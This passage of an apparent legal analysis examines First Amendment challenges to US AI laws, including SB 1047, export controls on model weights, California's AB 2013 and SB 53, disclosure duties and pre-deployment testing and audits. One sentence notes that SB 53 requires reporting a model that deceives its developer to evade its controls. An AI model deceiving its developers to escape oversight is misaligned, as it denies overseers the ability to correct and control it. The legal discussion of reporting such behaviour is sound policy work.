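California's vetoed SB 1047 combined the two approaches by using compute to decide which models it covered and danger to decide what their developers had to do. As Salib and his co-authors described the bill in the summer of 2024, a developer could certify that it had "reasonably exclud[ed] the possibility" that its model had certain extremely hazardous abilities, such as enabling biological weapons that cause mass casualties. Otherwise, it had to take precautions against people using the model in those ways. Salib and his co-authors conceded that a developer probably couldn't take adequate precautions after publishing the weights, so the bill would have restricted some open releases.

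Critics also objected to a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, because a developer can't shut down a copy on someone else's computer. Lawmakers narrowed the requirement to copies the developer controlled, but the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still warned that programmers would hesitate to build on models that someone might shut off. Others feared that a developer would be liable for what other people did after modifying its model.

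Salib and his co-authors replied that the bill restricted weights only when the developer could not certify the model as safe, and did not demand perfect safety. They compared the bill to a ban on open fires during a dry year, which is constitutional even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. They accepted that a version of the law could fail intermediate scrutiny, for example if officials rejected every certification without reading it or deliberately set a standard nobody could meet.

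The comparison with a fire ban works well for a model with proven dangerous abilities, but less well when the developer has to prove that a danger is absent, because testers can't try every prompt or every way of retraining a model. If no test could satisfy the standard, SB 1047 would have worked much like a ban on publishing any large model, even if officials acted in good faith.

The authors also suggested that the dangerous abilities the bill covered would fall into a category of speech the First Amendment barely protects, such as speech integral to crime. That argument is weak against someone who openly publishes a general-purpose model. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let a murdered woman's relatives sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded for purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals, and few AI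 developers have that intention.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on policy grounds. He wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. A developer challenging a compute-based ban would make almost the same argument in court.

### Export controls on weights

The Diffusion Rule was also the first American export control specifically for AI weights. It required a license to send the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations to any other country. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, officials would normally have approved applications for a list of close allies and refused them for other countries. An exception let American and allied companies move their own weights to secure facilities in most countries without a license. WilmerHale's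 *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that the control did not necessarily extend to a model's architecture or supporting code, which have a better claim to count as speech.

Published weights were exempt from the license requirement. Closed models less powerful than the best open one were also exempt, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls. If the most advanced published model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 would have needed no license. The threshold would have risen as developers published larger models.

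The exemption removed most of the speech problem. Daniel Bernstein had needed a license to put his encryption code online, but the Diffusion Rule let developers publish their weights without one. Its control on weights mainly affected private transfers of confidential files, so it resembled a security duty more than a ban on publication.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). It promised a replacement, which it published on November 19, 2026. The new rule restricts chips and remote access to computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule deleted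 the export classification for weights, and the firm's list of changes includes no new control on them.

The department can still restrict a particular company's models by letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. It also treats offering software for download abroad as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Developers can post weights freely because the general exemption for published material still applies. The department can narrow that exemption, as it did in 2020 when it removed some files for 3D-printed guns, so people needed a license to post them online. If it did the same for weights, developers would need a license to publish them, and a court that considered publishing weights to be speech would have to ask whether the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

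### Weights that are already public

A challenger to any publication ban would argue that it achieves little if people can download a similar model elsewhere. American judges have disagreed about this argument. The trial judge in *Corley* ordered the defendants to take down DeCSS even though it was already all over the internet, reasoning that refusing the order would reward people for spreading the program. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted an order against Andrew Bunner, who had posted the same program. The DVD industry had sued him for revealing a trade secret, and the court saw little secrecy left to protect. A safety law doesn't depend on secrecy, but the state still has to show that its ban reduces the danger.

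How much a ban on publishing weights would improve safety depends on how far open models trail closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and reports that the gap has since narrowed. In late 2026 the best open models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. Banning the publication of a model weaker than the best open ones would therefore do little for safety, but if the model were well ahead of them, a ban could delay the spread of a dangerous ability by several months. That would give software companies time to fix flaws and governments time to prepare.

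In 2024 the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time. It focused on marginal risk, meaning the danger that publication adds to what people can already do. Someone challenging a restriction could quote that finding, but the agency expressly left open restricting later models, and the models it assessed were much weaker than those of 2026.

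An essay in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push users toward Chinese models without slowing China down. The state could reply that a law may address part of a problem, as the Supreme Court said when it upheld the TikTok law. That reply is persuasive while American developers are ahead, but once a foreign developer publishes an equally dangerous model, an American ban mostly restricts American publishers. A legislature could keep a ban from becoming outdated by writing it to judge each model against what the public already has, much as the Diffusion Rule's moving threshold did.

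Some officials have considered restricting Chinese models. They suspect Chinese developers of training on American models' answers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warning that "open source is not open season on American IP." An article in Tech Policy Press argues against banning open models, foreign or domestic, but for holding their developers to the same risk-reduction duties as everyone else.

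Americans who want to read Chinese models' output could rely on *Lamont* to challenge a ban on downloading the weights, since the Court in that case protected people who wanted to receive foreign propaganda. The government would probably cite the TikTok decision in response, but that decision rested on the risk of data collection, and a downloaded model running offline sends no data to its developer.

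## Published safety frameworks and incident reports as compelled speech

A developer that challenges a limit on publishing model weights first has to persuade a judge that weights are speech, but it can challenge a disclosure duty without taking that step. A safety framework is a document in ordinary English that the state orders the company to write and post, so the compelled-speech question would arise whatever the company made.

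The First Amendment protects the choice not to speak. The Supreme Court held in 1943 that West Virginia could not make schoolchildren salute the flag, and in 1977 that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his license plate. But governments also demand tax returns, ingredient labels and accident reports, and few people regard these as attacks on free speech. Courts use tests for required disclosures to try to distinguish the two kinds of rule.

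### Three tests for a required disclosure

A law that makes someone deliver a particular message is normally content-based, so courts apply strict scrutiny by default. North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell each potential donor what share of the money they raised had gone to charity the year before. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it changed what fundraisers said while asking for support. The Court added that the state could collect the same figures and publish them itself.

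Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection. *Central Hudson* (1980) concerned a New York ban on advertising by electric utilities that promoted the use of electricity. The Supreme Court set out a four-part test. Commercial speech gets no protection if it is misleading or concerns unlawful activity. Otherwise, the government must show that its interest is substantial, that the rule directly advances it, and that the rule is no more extensive than necessary. New York had a substantial interest in saving energy, but it lost on the last part because the ban also covered advertisements for efficient appliances. For a disclosure law, the last part tests whether the state demanded more information than it needed.

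The test from *Zauderer* (1985) is more lenient. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device and promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but he didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to say so, because an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding facts. Under this test, a state can require a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

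*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) narrowed that test. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held 5–4 that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinic's own and because abortion is a controversial topic. California also required unlicensed centers to disclose, in as many as 13 languages, that they were unlicensed. The Court rejected that rule even assuming *Zauderer* applied, because California had shown only a hypothetical harm.

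A developer could use that last point against a frontier AI law, because no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind the statutes define. The state would respond by citing test results and near misses. It could also quote *NIFLA*, where the Court said it was not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible."

Lower courts have struggled to interpret the word "uncontroversial." In 2019 the Ninth Circuit let Berkeley require phone shops to post a notice that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines, because the notice did not make retailers take sides in a heated political dispute. In 2023 the same court rejected a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about whether it causes cancer. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) concludes that a controversy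 no longer has to be political to defeat the lenient test. Experts disagree about catastrophic risk from AI, so a state would be unwise to make developers announce that their products might cause a disaster.

### Reports that asked for opinions

The Ninth Circuit blocked two California disclosure laws in 2024. One, AB 587, required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year on how they moderated content. They had to explain whether and how their rules defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith wrote that this forced a platform "to reveal its policy opinion about contentious issues," in a passage that AEI quotes. The court held that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny.

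Smith objected to only some disclosures about moderation. He wrote that a platform's *existing* terms of service and moderation policies might be commercial speech. AB 587 went further because it required a company to restate its practices in categories the state had chosen, and so to take a position on what belonged in them.

*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a law on children's privacy and safety online. Before offering a new service that children were likely to use, a company had to assess whether the service's design could expose them to harmful content, and write a plan to reduce the risk. The attorney general could ask for the assessment but had to keep it confidential. The Ninth Circuit again applied strict scrutiny, because the law required companies to give their opinion on what content might harm children and then act on that opinion.

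*NetChoice* is the most worrying precedent for SB 53 because the children's law in that case also required companies to assess a risk and explain how they would reduce it. But that risk was exposure to other people's lawful speech, so the companies' assessments would determine what children could read. SB 53 covers the risk of deaths, injuries and property damage. The two laws are most similar where the danger comes from a model's answers rather than its actions.

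### A drug-price law that survived

A third decision favors the states. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report to a state agency when they raise the price of certain expensive drugs by 10 percent or more in a year. Manufacturers must disclose costs, revenue and profit, and explain in a narrative why the price rose. The agency posts most of this information online. In the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), Judge Lucy Koh upheld the reporting requirement. She classified the reports as commercial speech because they gave economic information about particular products on the market. She did not decide whether *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer* applied, because the law survived *Central Hudson*, the stricter test.

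Koh also distinguished a report to an agency from a message a company must deliver directly to the public. She saw "several compelling reasons" not to presume that every report to the government needs strict scrutiny. Federal appeals courts had upheld requirements to report large cash payments to the tax authorities and investment holdings to securities regulators, without treating either as compelled speech. A First Circuit opinion she quoted listed accident and spill reports among "literally thousands" of similar rules. On this approach, strict scrutiny would apply only if a report made the company express a political or ideological view.

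Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part. He would have upheld the duties to report prices and revenue, but he thought a company that has to explain its pricing strategy is no longer engaged in commercial speech. The disagreement matters for AI because a safety framework also consists largely of explanations.

The drug manufacturers asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. Their first question, as given in SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day*, is whether intermediate scrutiny applies to a government reporting requirement merely because it aims to correct an imbalance of information about a product. The Court's docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026) shows that xAI filed its own brief. In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*.

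California's climate disclosure laws pose a similar problem. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on how climate change threatens their finances and what they are doing about it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued. In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California declined to block either law (*Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). That November, the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261, the law that requires companies to assess risk, for the duration of the appeal and left SB 253 in force. The Ninth Circuit gave no reasons, so its order sets no precedent.

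### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The first big test of a disclosure law written for AI developers concerns AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. It covers systems released since January 2022 and has no minimum company size. The summary must address twelve topics, including:

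- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- the number and types of data points, which the developer may give in general ranges;
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information;
- how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, and why the developer cleaned or modified them;
- when the developer collected the data, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that software generated.

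AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects California to enforce it through the state's general unfair competition law. He also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries instead of suing.

xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX, sued on December 29, 2025, and posted a limited summary the next day. It argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation, and was too vague to follow. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to issue a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against xAI during the case.

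Bernal accepted that xAI could sue, because the state had not ruled out enforcing AB 2013 against the company. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he then found that AB 2013 requires disclosure directly to the public, unlike Oregon's law, which required reports to an agency. Under *Stolfi*, strict scrutiny would therefore apply unless the summaries were commercial speech.

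Judge Bernal concluded that the training data disclosures California requires were probably commercial speech. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, he relied on earlier Ninth Circuit cases, which treat a required disclosure as commercial if it informs people about an actual or potential transaction. For example, before relying on a model's medical answers, a customer might want to know whether the developer trained it on medical data. xAI argued that California's real aim was to eliminate biased data and so influence what Grok says. Bernal replied that the passage about bias came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that the statute itself contained nothing about bias or about controlling a model's outputs.

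Bernal then had to choose between the two tests for commercial speech. He said he might be inclined to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, which would satisfy *Zauderer*. But the Supreme Court had rarely used that test outside misleading advertising, and AB 2013 was even further from that setting, so he applied *Central Hudson*. (*Zauderer* is the more lenient test, although PPC Land calls it the stricter one.) His choice is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's decision on Berkeley's phone notice, which applied *Zauderer* even though the city was not trying to correct a deception.

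Applying *Central Hudson*, Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he also said that evidence might show they had little use, or that California had asked for more than it needed. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning its First Amendment claim, but not that it was likely to win, which it had to show to get an injunction.

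The other claims failed mainly for lack of detail. xAI described how datasets in general could be trade secrets but didn't show that its own were unusual. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals." On the vagueness claim, Bernal observed that xAI had used the word "dataset," which it called unclear, throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

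### The appeal

xAI appealed, and Bernal paused the case in his court. On appeal xAI argues that commercial speech covers only speech that proposes a sale, and that it has no commercial reason to publish these summaries. It also compares AB 2013 to the law in *X Corp.*, pointing to the two topics that ask about a developer's purposes.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, answers that companies seldom want to make the disclosures the law requires. No tobacco company has a commercial reason to print health warnings. The brief argues that explaining why a developer cleans its data is not political, and it notes that xAI writes its own summary and can add whatever context it likes. The brief also compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label, and xAI itself had compared training data to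 ingredients when it argued about trade secrets at the hearing before Bernal. The comparison fits most of the twelve topics well, though food labels don't have to explain why the manufacturer chose the recipe.

The Knight Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University, also supports relaxed review. It says in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that accurate information about commercial products helps people as consumers and as citizens.

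Three Ninth Circuit judges heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The question is fair because almost any fact about a company could interest some customer. California could answer that *Central Hudson* already limits that power, but it would then have to accept the stricter test. The court had not ruled by November 28.

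The court's reasoning will matter more for SB 53 than the result. If xAI loses because it offered too little detail, other transparency laws will be about as secure as they are now. If the court holds that the summaries are not commercial speech, strict scrutiny will probably apply to every public disclosure in SB 53 that is less closely tied to a product than training data is. A ruling that *Zauderer* applies would protect the factual parts of SB 53 but leave the parts that call for judgment open to dispute.

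### The frontier laws, duty by duty

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 don't dictate a developer's wording, unlike the warning labels that courts have struck down. California will soon require social media platforms to display a mental health warning, and the trade group NetChoice says this would make them "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. A frontier developer writes its own document and may say that it considers the risks small, but it must address the subjects the legislature chose, and some of those subjects require more than facts.

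| Duty | What calls for fact | What calls for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Release date, languages, intended uses | Very little |
| Safety framework | The tests, security measures and review steps the company uses | How much danger it will accept, and whether its safeguards are enough |
| Published summary of risk assessments | Which tests it ran, the results, whether outsiders took part | What the results imply about catastrophic risk |
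| Incident report to the state | What happened and when | In some cases, whether the event counts as an incident |
| Report to the state on internal use | Which assessments the company made | How serious the risk is |

**Publishing a framework.** A framework mostly describes what the company does, and *X Corp.* suggests that a company's existing policies may be commercial speech. A developer would reply that these laws don't stop at existing policies. One that has never decided how to recognize a dangerous capability must now decide and publish its answer. It must also organize that answer around the legislature's definition of catastrophic risk, which resembles the state-made categories in *X Corp.*

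The state has a good response to the second point. Reasonable people disagree about what counts as extremism, but few would dispute that an event killing more than 50 people is a catastrophe. The developer can also still write that its model could never cause one.

Bernal thought training-data summaries inform a commercial transaction, but it is less clear that safety frameworks do. Some business customers surely care how a developer handles severe risks, but legislators mainly wanted to protect bystanders. *Zauderer* may still apply. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), the Second Circuit applied it to Vermont's labels for lamps containing mercury. The labels were meant to keep mercury out of the environment, and so protected many people who never bought a lamp. New York can rely on that decision. California can cite the Berkeley phone case for the point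 that *Zauderer* covers more than deception, though the people protected in that case were also the customers.

A more recent New York case, *Volokh v. James* (2025), concerned a state law that requires social media networks to publish a policy on hateful conduct. The Second Circuit asked New York's highest court to explain the law, because the law's validity depended on whether a network had to adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct or could describe its own policy. The RAISE Act would be much easier to defend if a court read it as requiring developers only to describe their own practices.

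Illinois must address *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), in which the Seventh Circuit struck down a state law requiring retailers to put a sticker reading "18" on sexually explicit video games. The court contrasted the sticker, which expressed an opinion about a game, with a statement that a product contains a particular chemical. A developer could argue that any passage of a safety framework in which it has to rate its own model's danger is also an opinion.

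**Describing risk assessments.** Suppose a developer gives its model 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus, all written by an outside laboratory, and the model answers 62 correctly. The score and the source of the questions are facts. Whether a model with that score would help a novice build a weapon is a judgment on which experts may differ. The statutes require a summary of the assessments and their results, so a court would probably have to decide whether "results" includes that judgment.

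A state could defend the requirement even if it does. The Oregon law in *Stolfi* asked companies to explain their decisions, and in 2023 the Fifth Circuit applied *Zauderer* to a federal rule that made companies give their reasons for buying back their own shares. Both cases treat a company's account of its own reasoning as information about the company. *NetChoice* supports the opposite view, and a judge in California would have to consider it. The state's safest reading is that the developer must report what it tested and concluded, but need not agree that the subject is important. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments where possible, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a disputed issue.

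The duty to file confidential incident reports is among the easiest to defend. Hospitals, airlines and makers of medical devices already tell regulators when something goes wrong, and a developer that reports the theft of a model's weights only has to state a fact. SB 53 also requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to evade the developer's controls, but only if the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This requirement is less clear-cut because the developer must judge the risk before it knows whether it has to report.

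The duty to submit regular summaries of risk from internal use is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Large developers send these summaries to the state in confidence, but confidentiality did not shield the assessment requirement in *NetChoice* from First Amendment scrutiny. The commercial-speech argument is also weakest here, because a model used only internally is not for sale. If courts presume that strict scrutiny applies to all noncommercial reports, this duty could face a harder test than the public framework does. If they follow Koh's preferred approach, it would probably count as routine regulatory reporting. *O'Day* could therefore matter more to this duty than the ruling on AB 2013.

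The states have at least reduced the trade-secret problem. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, as Sokhansanj points out, whereas AB 2013 has no such exception.

California's rule against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk restricts speech instead of compelling it. The rule is easy to defend when a developer is describing its product to customers, because misleading commercial speech gets no protection under the first part of *Central Hudson*. It is harder to defend when a chief executive writes a newspaper column on whether AI threatens humanity. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. California's law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, which should protect most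 honest opinions.

Securities law offers a way to handle developers' opinions about risk. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. It can still mislead investors if the speaker omits important facts about how it formed the opinion. By the same reasoning, a developer could safely write "we believe the risk is low" unless it withheld its own test results that clearly pointed the other way.

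### Who has challenged these laws

Nobody appears to have sued over SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. Developers may see little reason to sue, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had voluntarily published safety frameworks before California required them. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53 before the governor signed it, and even xAI published a frontier AI framework two days before the law took effect.

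In an executive order signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. The order cannot repeal a state law, and judges don't have to accept the administration's view of which disclosures are unconstitutional.

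A developer that changed its mind about SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026, could still sue, but its delay might make a preliminary injunction hard to get. In July 2026 xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images, nearly three months after the governor signed it. The judge refused a preliminary injunction mainly because xAI had waited so long, and did not discuss whether its First Amendment claim was likely to succeed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

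## Pre-deployment testing, audits and required safeguards

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but none prescribes a test or a passing score. Suppose a state went further and required an outside laboratory to make 500 attempts, using any prompts it liked, to get a new frontier model to give working help with growing or spreading a dangerous pathogen. If the model helped in more than five attempts, the developer could not release it until a corrected version passed, so a model that helped in 40 would be blocked.

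That mandate has six steps, and a court would not treat them all alike:

1. The laboratory runs the tests.
2. The developer gives the laboratory access to the model.
3. The developer reports the results to a state agency.
4. The developer publishes the results.
5. The model has to meet the standard.
6. The developer changes a model that failed.

### From the test to the published result

A court would probably treat the pre-deployment test as conduct and, following *Arcara*, apply rational-basis review. Although the test consists of questions and answers, nobody uses it to communicate. The testing laboratory reads the answers only to count the dangerous ones, and the public never sees them. The developer could cite *NetChoice v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a duty to assess risks to children, but that law required companies to write down their own opinions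 about harmful content. Here the laboratory chooses the prompts and counts the results, so the developer doesn't have to give an opinion.

Giving the laboratory access resembles letting in a building inspector. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, the Supreme Court let Congress pressure law schools to admit military recruiters because the law regulated the schools' conduct without restricting what they could say. A developer has better objections outside the First Amendment, such as that the state was taking its trade secrets or that the access amounted to an unreasonable search. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because owners could not have a neutral official review the demand first.

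The third and fourth steps do involve speech, so courts would apply the tests for compelled disclosure. A statement such as "The model helped in 40 of 500 attempts" is clearly factual. The state would be unwise to demand the successful prompts as well, because publishing them would show attackers what works.

### Drug trials and crash tests

The first four steps have close parallels in product safety. A drug company tests a new medicine on a few dozen people, then on hundreds and often thousands, and sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration. Mark and Scher suggest a similar staged process for AI, because regulators would be involved throughout development and less likely to discover a new danger only after approval.

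Carmakers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles without waiting for an official's approval. Federal rules require a new car to protect a dummy in a crash into a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles an hour. For a dummy the size of an average man, a score calculated from the head's acceleration may not exceed 700. The government buys some cars, crashes them, and can order a recall if they fail. Nobody seriously argues that the First Amendment bars any of this, including the requirement that manufacturers print the government's star ratings for safety on the window sticker.

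The comparison between AI models and products like cars fails once the product has to change. Training a model to refuse certain questions removes explanations that some people wanted to read, whereas strengthening a car door doesn't deprive anyone of an idea. A dangerous answer also causes harm only if someone reads it and acts on it, while a weak door injures the passenger directly.

Drug law shows how the analysis changes when a safety rule restricts speech. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), the Second Circuit overturned the conviction of a salesman who had promoted a drug for uses the FDA had not approved. The court would not let prosecutors punish truthful promotion of a lawful drug, but it did not question the FDA's power to keep an untested drug off the market.

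### Failing the test and fixing the model

The developer whose model helped in 40 attempts can't release it yet. If an official had to approve the next version, that would be a permit scheme, and the developer would demand the safeguards that the Constitution requires of permits for speech. Mark and Scher call such a scheme an "administrative prior restraint" and expect courts to allow it if the procedure is sound. The state could weaken the objection by copying the rules for cars, so that the developer would certify that its model had passed, release it, and face a penalty if the certificate was false.

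Self-certification doesn't remove the objection about outputs, because a model would still fail based on the information in its answers. In Lawfare, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein consider a similar test, in which experts try to make a model design a new bioweapon. If the developer couldn't block such requests, it would have to shelve the model until safety methods improved. They think the First Amendment would allow this, since they don't consider outputs to be anyone's protected expression. A judge who gave more weight to readers' rights would probably follow *Humanitarian Law Project* and require a stronger justification. The state would have a stronger case if it let the developer release the model with the dangerous abilities disabled, because shelving a model also withholds its harmless answers.

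The developer could do that by training the model to refuse, adding a classifier that blocks dangerous conversations, leaving certain virology papers out of the training data, or reserving advanced biology for verified scientists. A law that requires only the result interferes less with the developer's choices than one that dictates the method. An order to exclude particular papers would be the most intrusive, because the developer could compare it to telling a library which books to remove. An order to give users a scripted warning would add a compelled-speech problem.

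Suppose the developer chooses a classifier, and the model then passes the test, helping in only three of 500 attempts. The classifier also blocks 300 of every 10,000 ordinary questions about vaccines and crop diseases. A court applying heightened scrutiny would weigh those blocked questions as a burden on speech. Giving verified scientists access to the blocked subjects would reduce that burden, though students and journalists would still lose some answers.

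A state could require other safeguards without restricting anything a user reads. Mark and Scher, for example, compare the built-in accident protections that nuclear plants must have to isolating a model from outside networks and preventing anyone from copying its weights. Requiring a test in which an agent attacks a mock computer network wouldn't restrict what users read either, because the developer would then have to limit what the agent does.

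### If the test measures political bias

Now suppose the laboratory asks the model 500 questions about abortion, taxes and immigration. A panel scores each answer on a political scale from left to right, and the developer is not allowed to release the model if the average is too far from the center.

Testing for political slant follows the same procedure, but the First Amendment problem begins at the first step. A state tests for help with pathogens because it wants to prevent an epidemic, whereas it tests for political slant because it cares about the opinions people will read. That interest fails the third O'Brien condition, which requires it to be unrelated to suppressing expression. Even a duty to run the test and report the score would be suspect. A panel would have to decide where the center lies on abortion, for example, and a developer that had to publish the score would be announcing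 the panel's view of its politics. *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which rejected forced reports about contentious subjects, would be a strong precedent for the developer.

Courts would almost certainly strike down the passing mark. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance." Texas wanted social media feeds to treat viewpoints more evenly, and the Court held that this was not a valid reason to change what private companies published. The required fix would be even harder to defend, because the state would be telling a developer how its model should discuss abortion.

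A state could not easily avoid First Amendment scrutiny by arguing that model outputs are unprotected. In *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), the Court explained that a city may ban obscenity but may not ban only the obscene works that criticize the city government.

Tests for discrimination fall between the two examples. A state can check whether a hiring model rejects applicants because of race without judging the model's opinions. Colorado's AI Act was harder to defend because it defined some unequal treatment as unlawful but exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." xAI argued that this forced developers to take sides. Akerman reports that Colorado repealed the act before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

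The federal government has more freedom when it buys models for its own staff. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a plan for agencies to buy only frontier models that reflect "objective truth." But in 2013 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not require groups that took federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. By the same reasoning, the government would have a weak legal case if it refused to buy from a company because of the opinions in the chatbot that company offers the public.

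### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly requires large frontier developers to undergo audits starting January 1, 2028, and gives a company that becomes one later 90 days to comply. The requirement includes access for the auditor and publication, but it sets no standard that a company must meet to pass. The auditor checks the company's compliance and does not have to test the model. The report must describe any material departures from the rules, and the lead auditor must sign it. An unfavorable report doesn't block a release, although the attorney general could use it as evidence in a suit for violating the framework.

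The duty to give the auditor access is unlikely to raise a serious speech issue. The developer may make the auditor work on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. The publication duty raises a harder speech question, because the developer must post the auditor's redacted report and a high-level summary of the findings on its own website.

The Supreme Court has been wary of laws that make companies distribute other people's views. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), it ruled that California could not make a utility put a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. But in *PruneYard v. Robins* (1980), it let the state require a shopping center to admit students collecting signatures, partly because visitors were unlikely to attribute the students' views to the owner, who could also post a sign disagreeing with them.

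The auditor's report is closer to *PruneYard* on attribution because the auditor signs it and the developer can post a reply beside it. Illinois also lets the developer choose the auditor, whereas California had given the envelope space to a group that opposed the utility in its rate cases. Investors are used to seeing outside accountants' opinions on companies' finances in public companies' annual reports. A court would therefore probably not attribute the auditor's opinion to the developer, but the state would still have to justify making the developer publish it.

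The developer writes the summary, so it is the developer's own speech, but it can attribute the opinion to the auditor. "The auditor found two material departures from our framework" is true even if the developer thinks the auditor was wrong. The law would be much harder to defend in court if it made the developer state the auditor's conclusions as its own. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit rejected a rule that made companies say their products had not been found "conflict free," meaning free of minerals that financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court thought the phrase made a company confess to moral responsibility for the war.

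Akerman considers audit findings factual because they describe what auditors found. This is convincing when an auditor finds that a company skipped a review it had promised, but less so when the auditor judges whether the company's controls are good enough. TechNet, an industry group, complained before the bill passed that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If auditors still have no common standards in 2028, a developer could argue that audit reports are too much a matter of opinion for Zauderer review.

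The law firm Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois audit to those in the EU's Digital Services Act and South Carolina's code for children's online services. The Illinois audit is easier to defend under the First Amendment because its auditors check safeguards against mass casualties and don't have to judge how a platform handles lawful speech.

### The White House accord and its auditors

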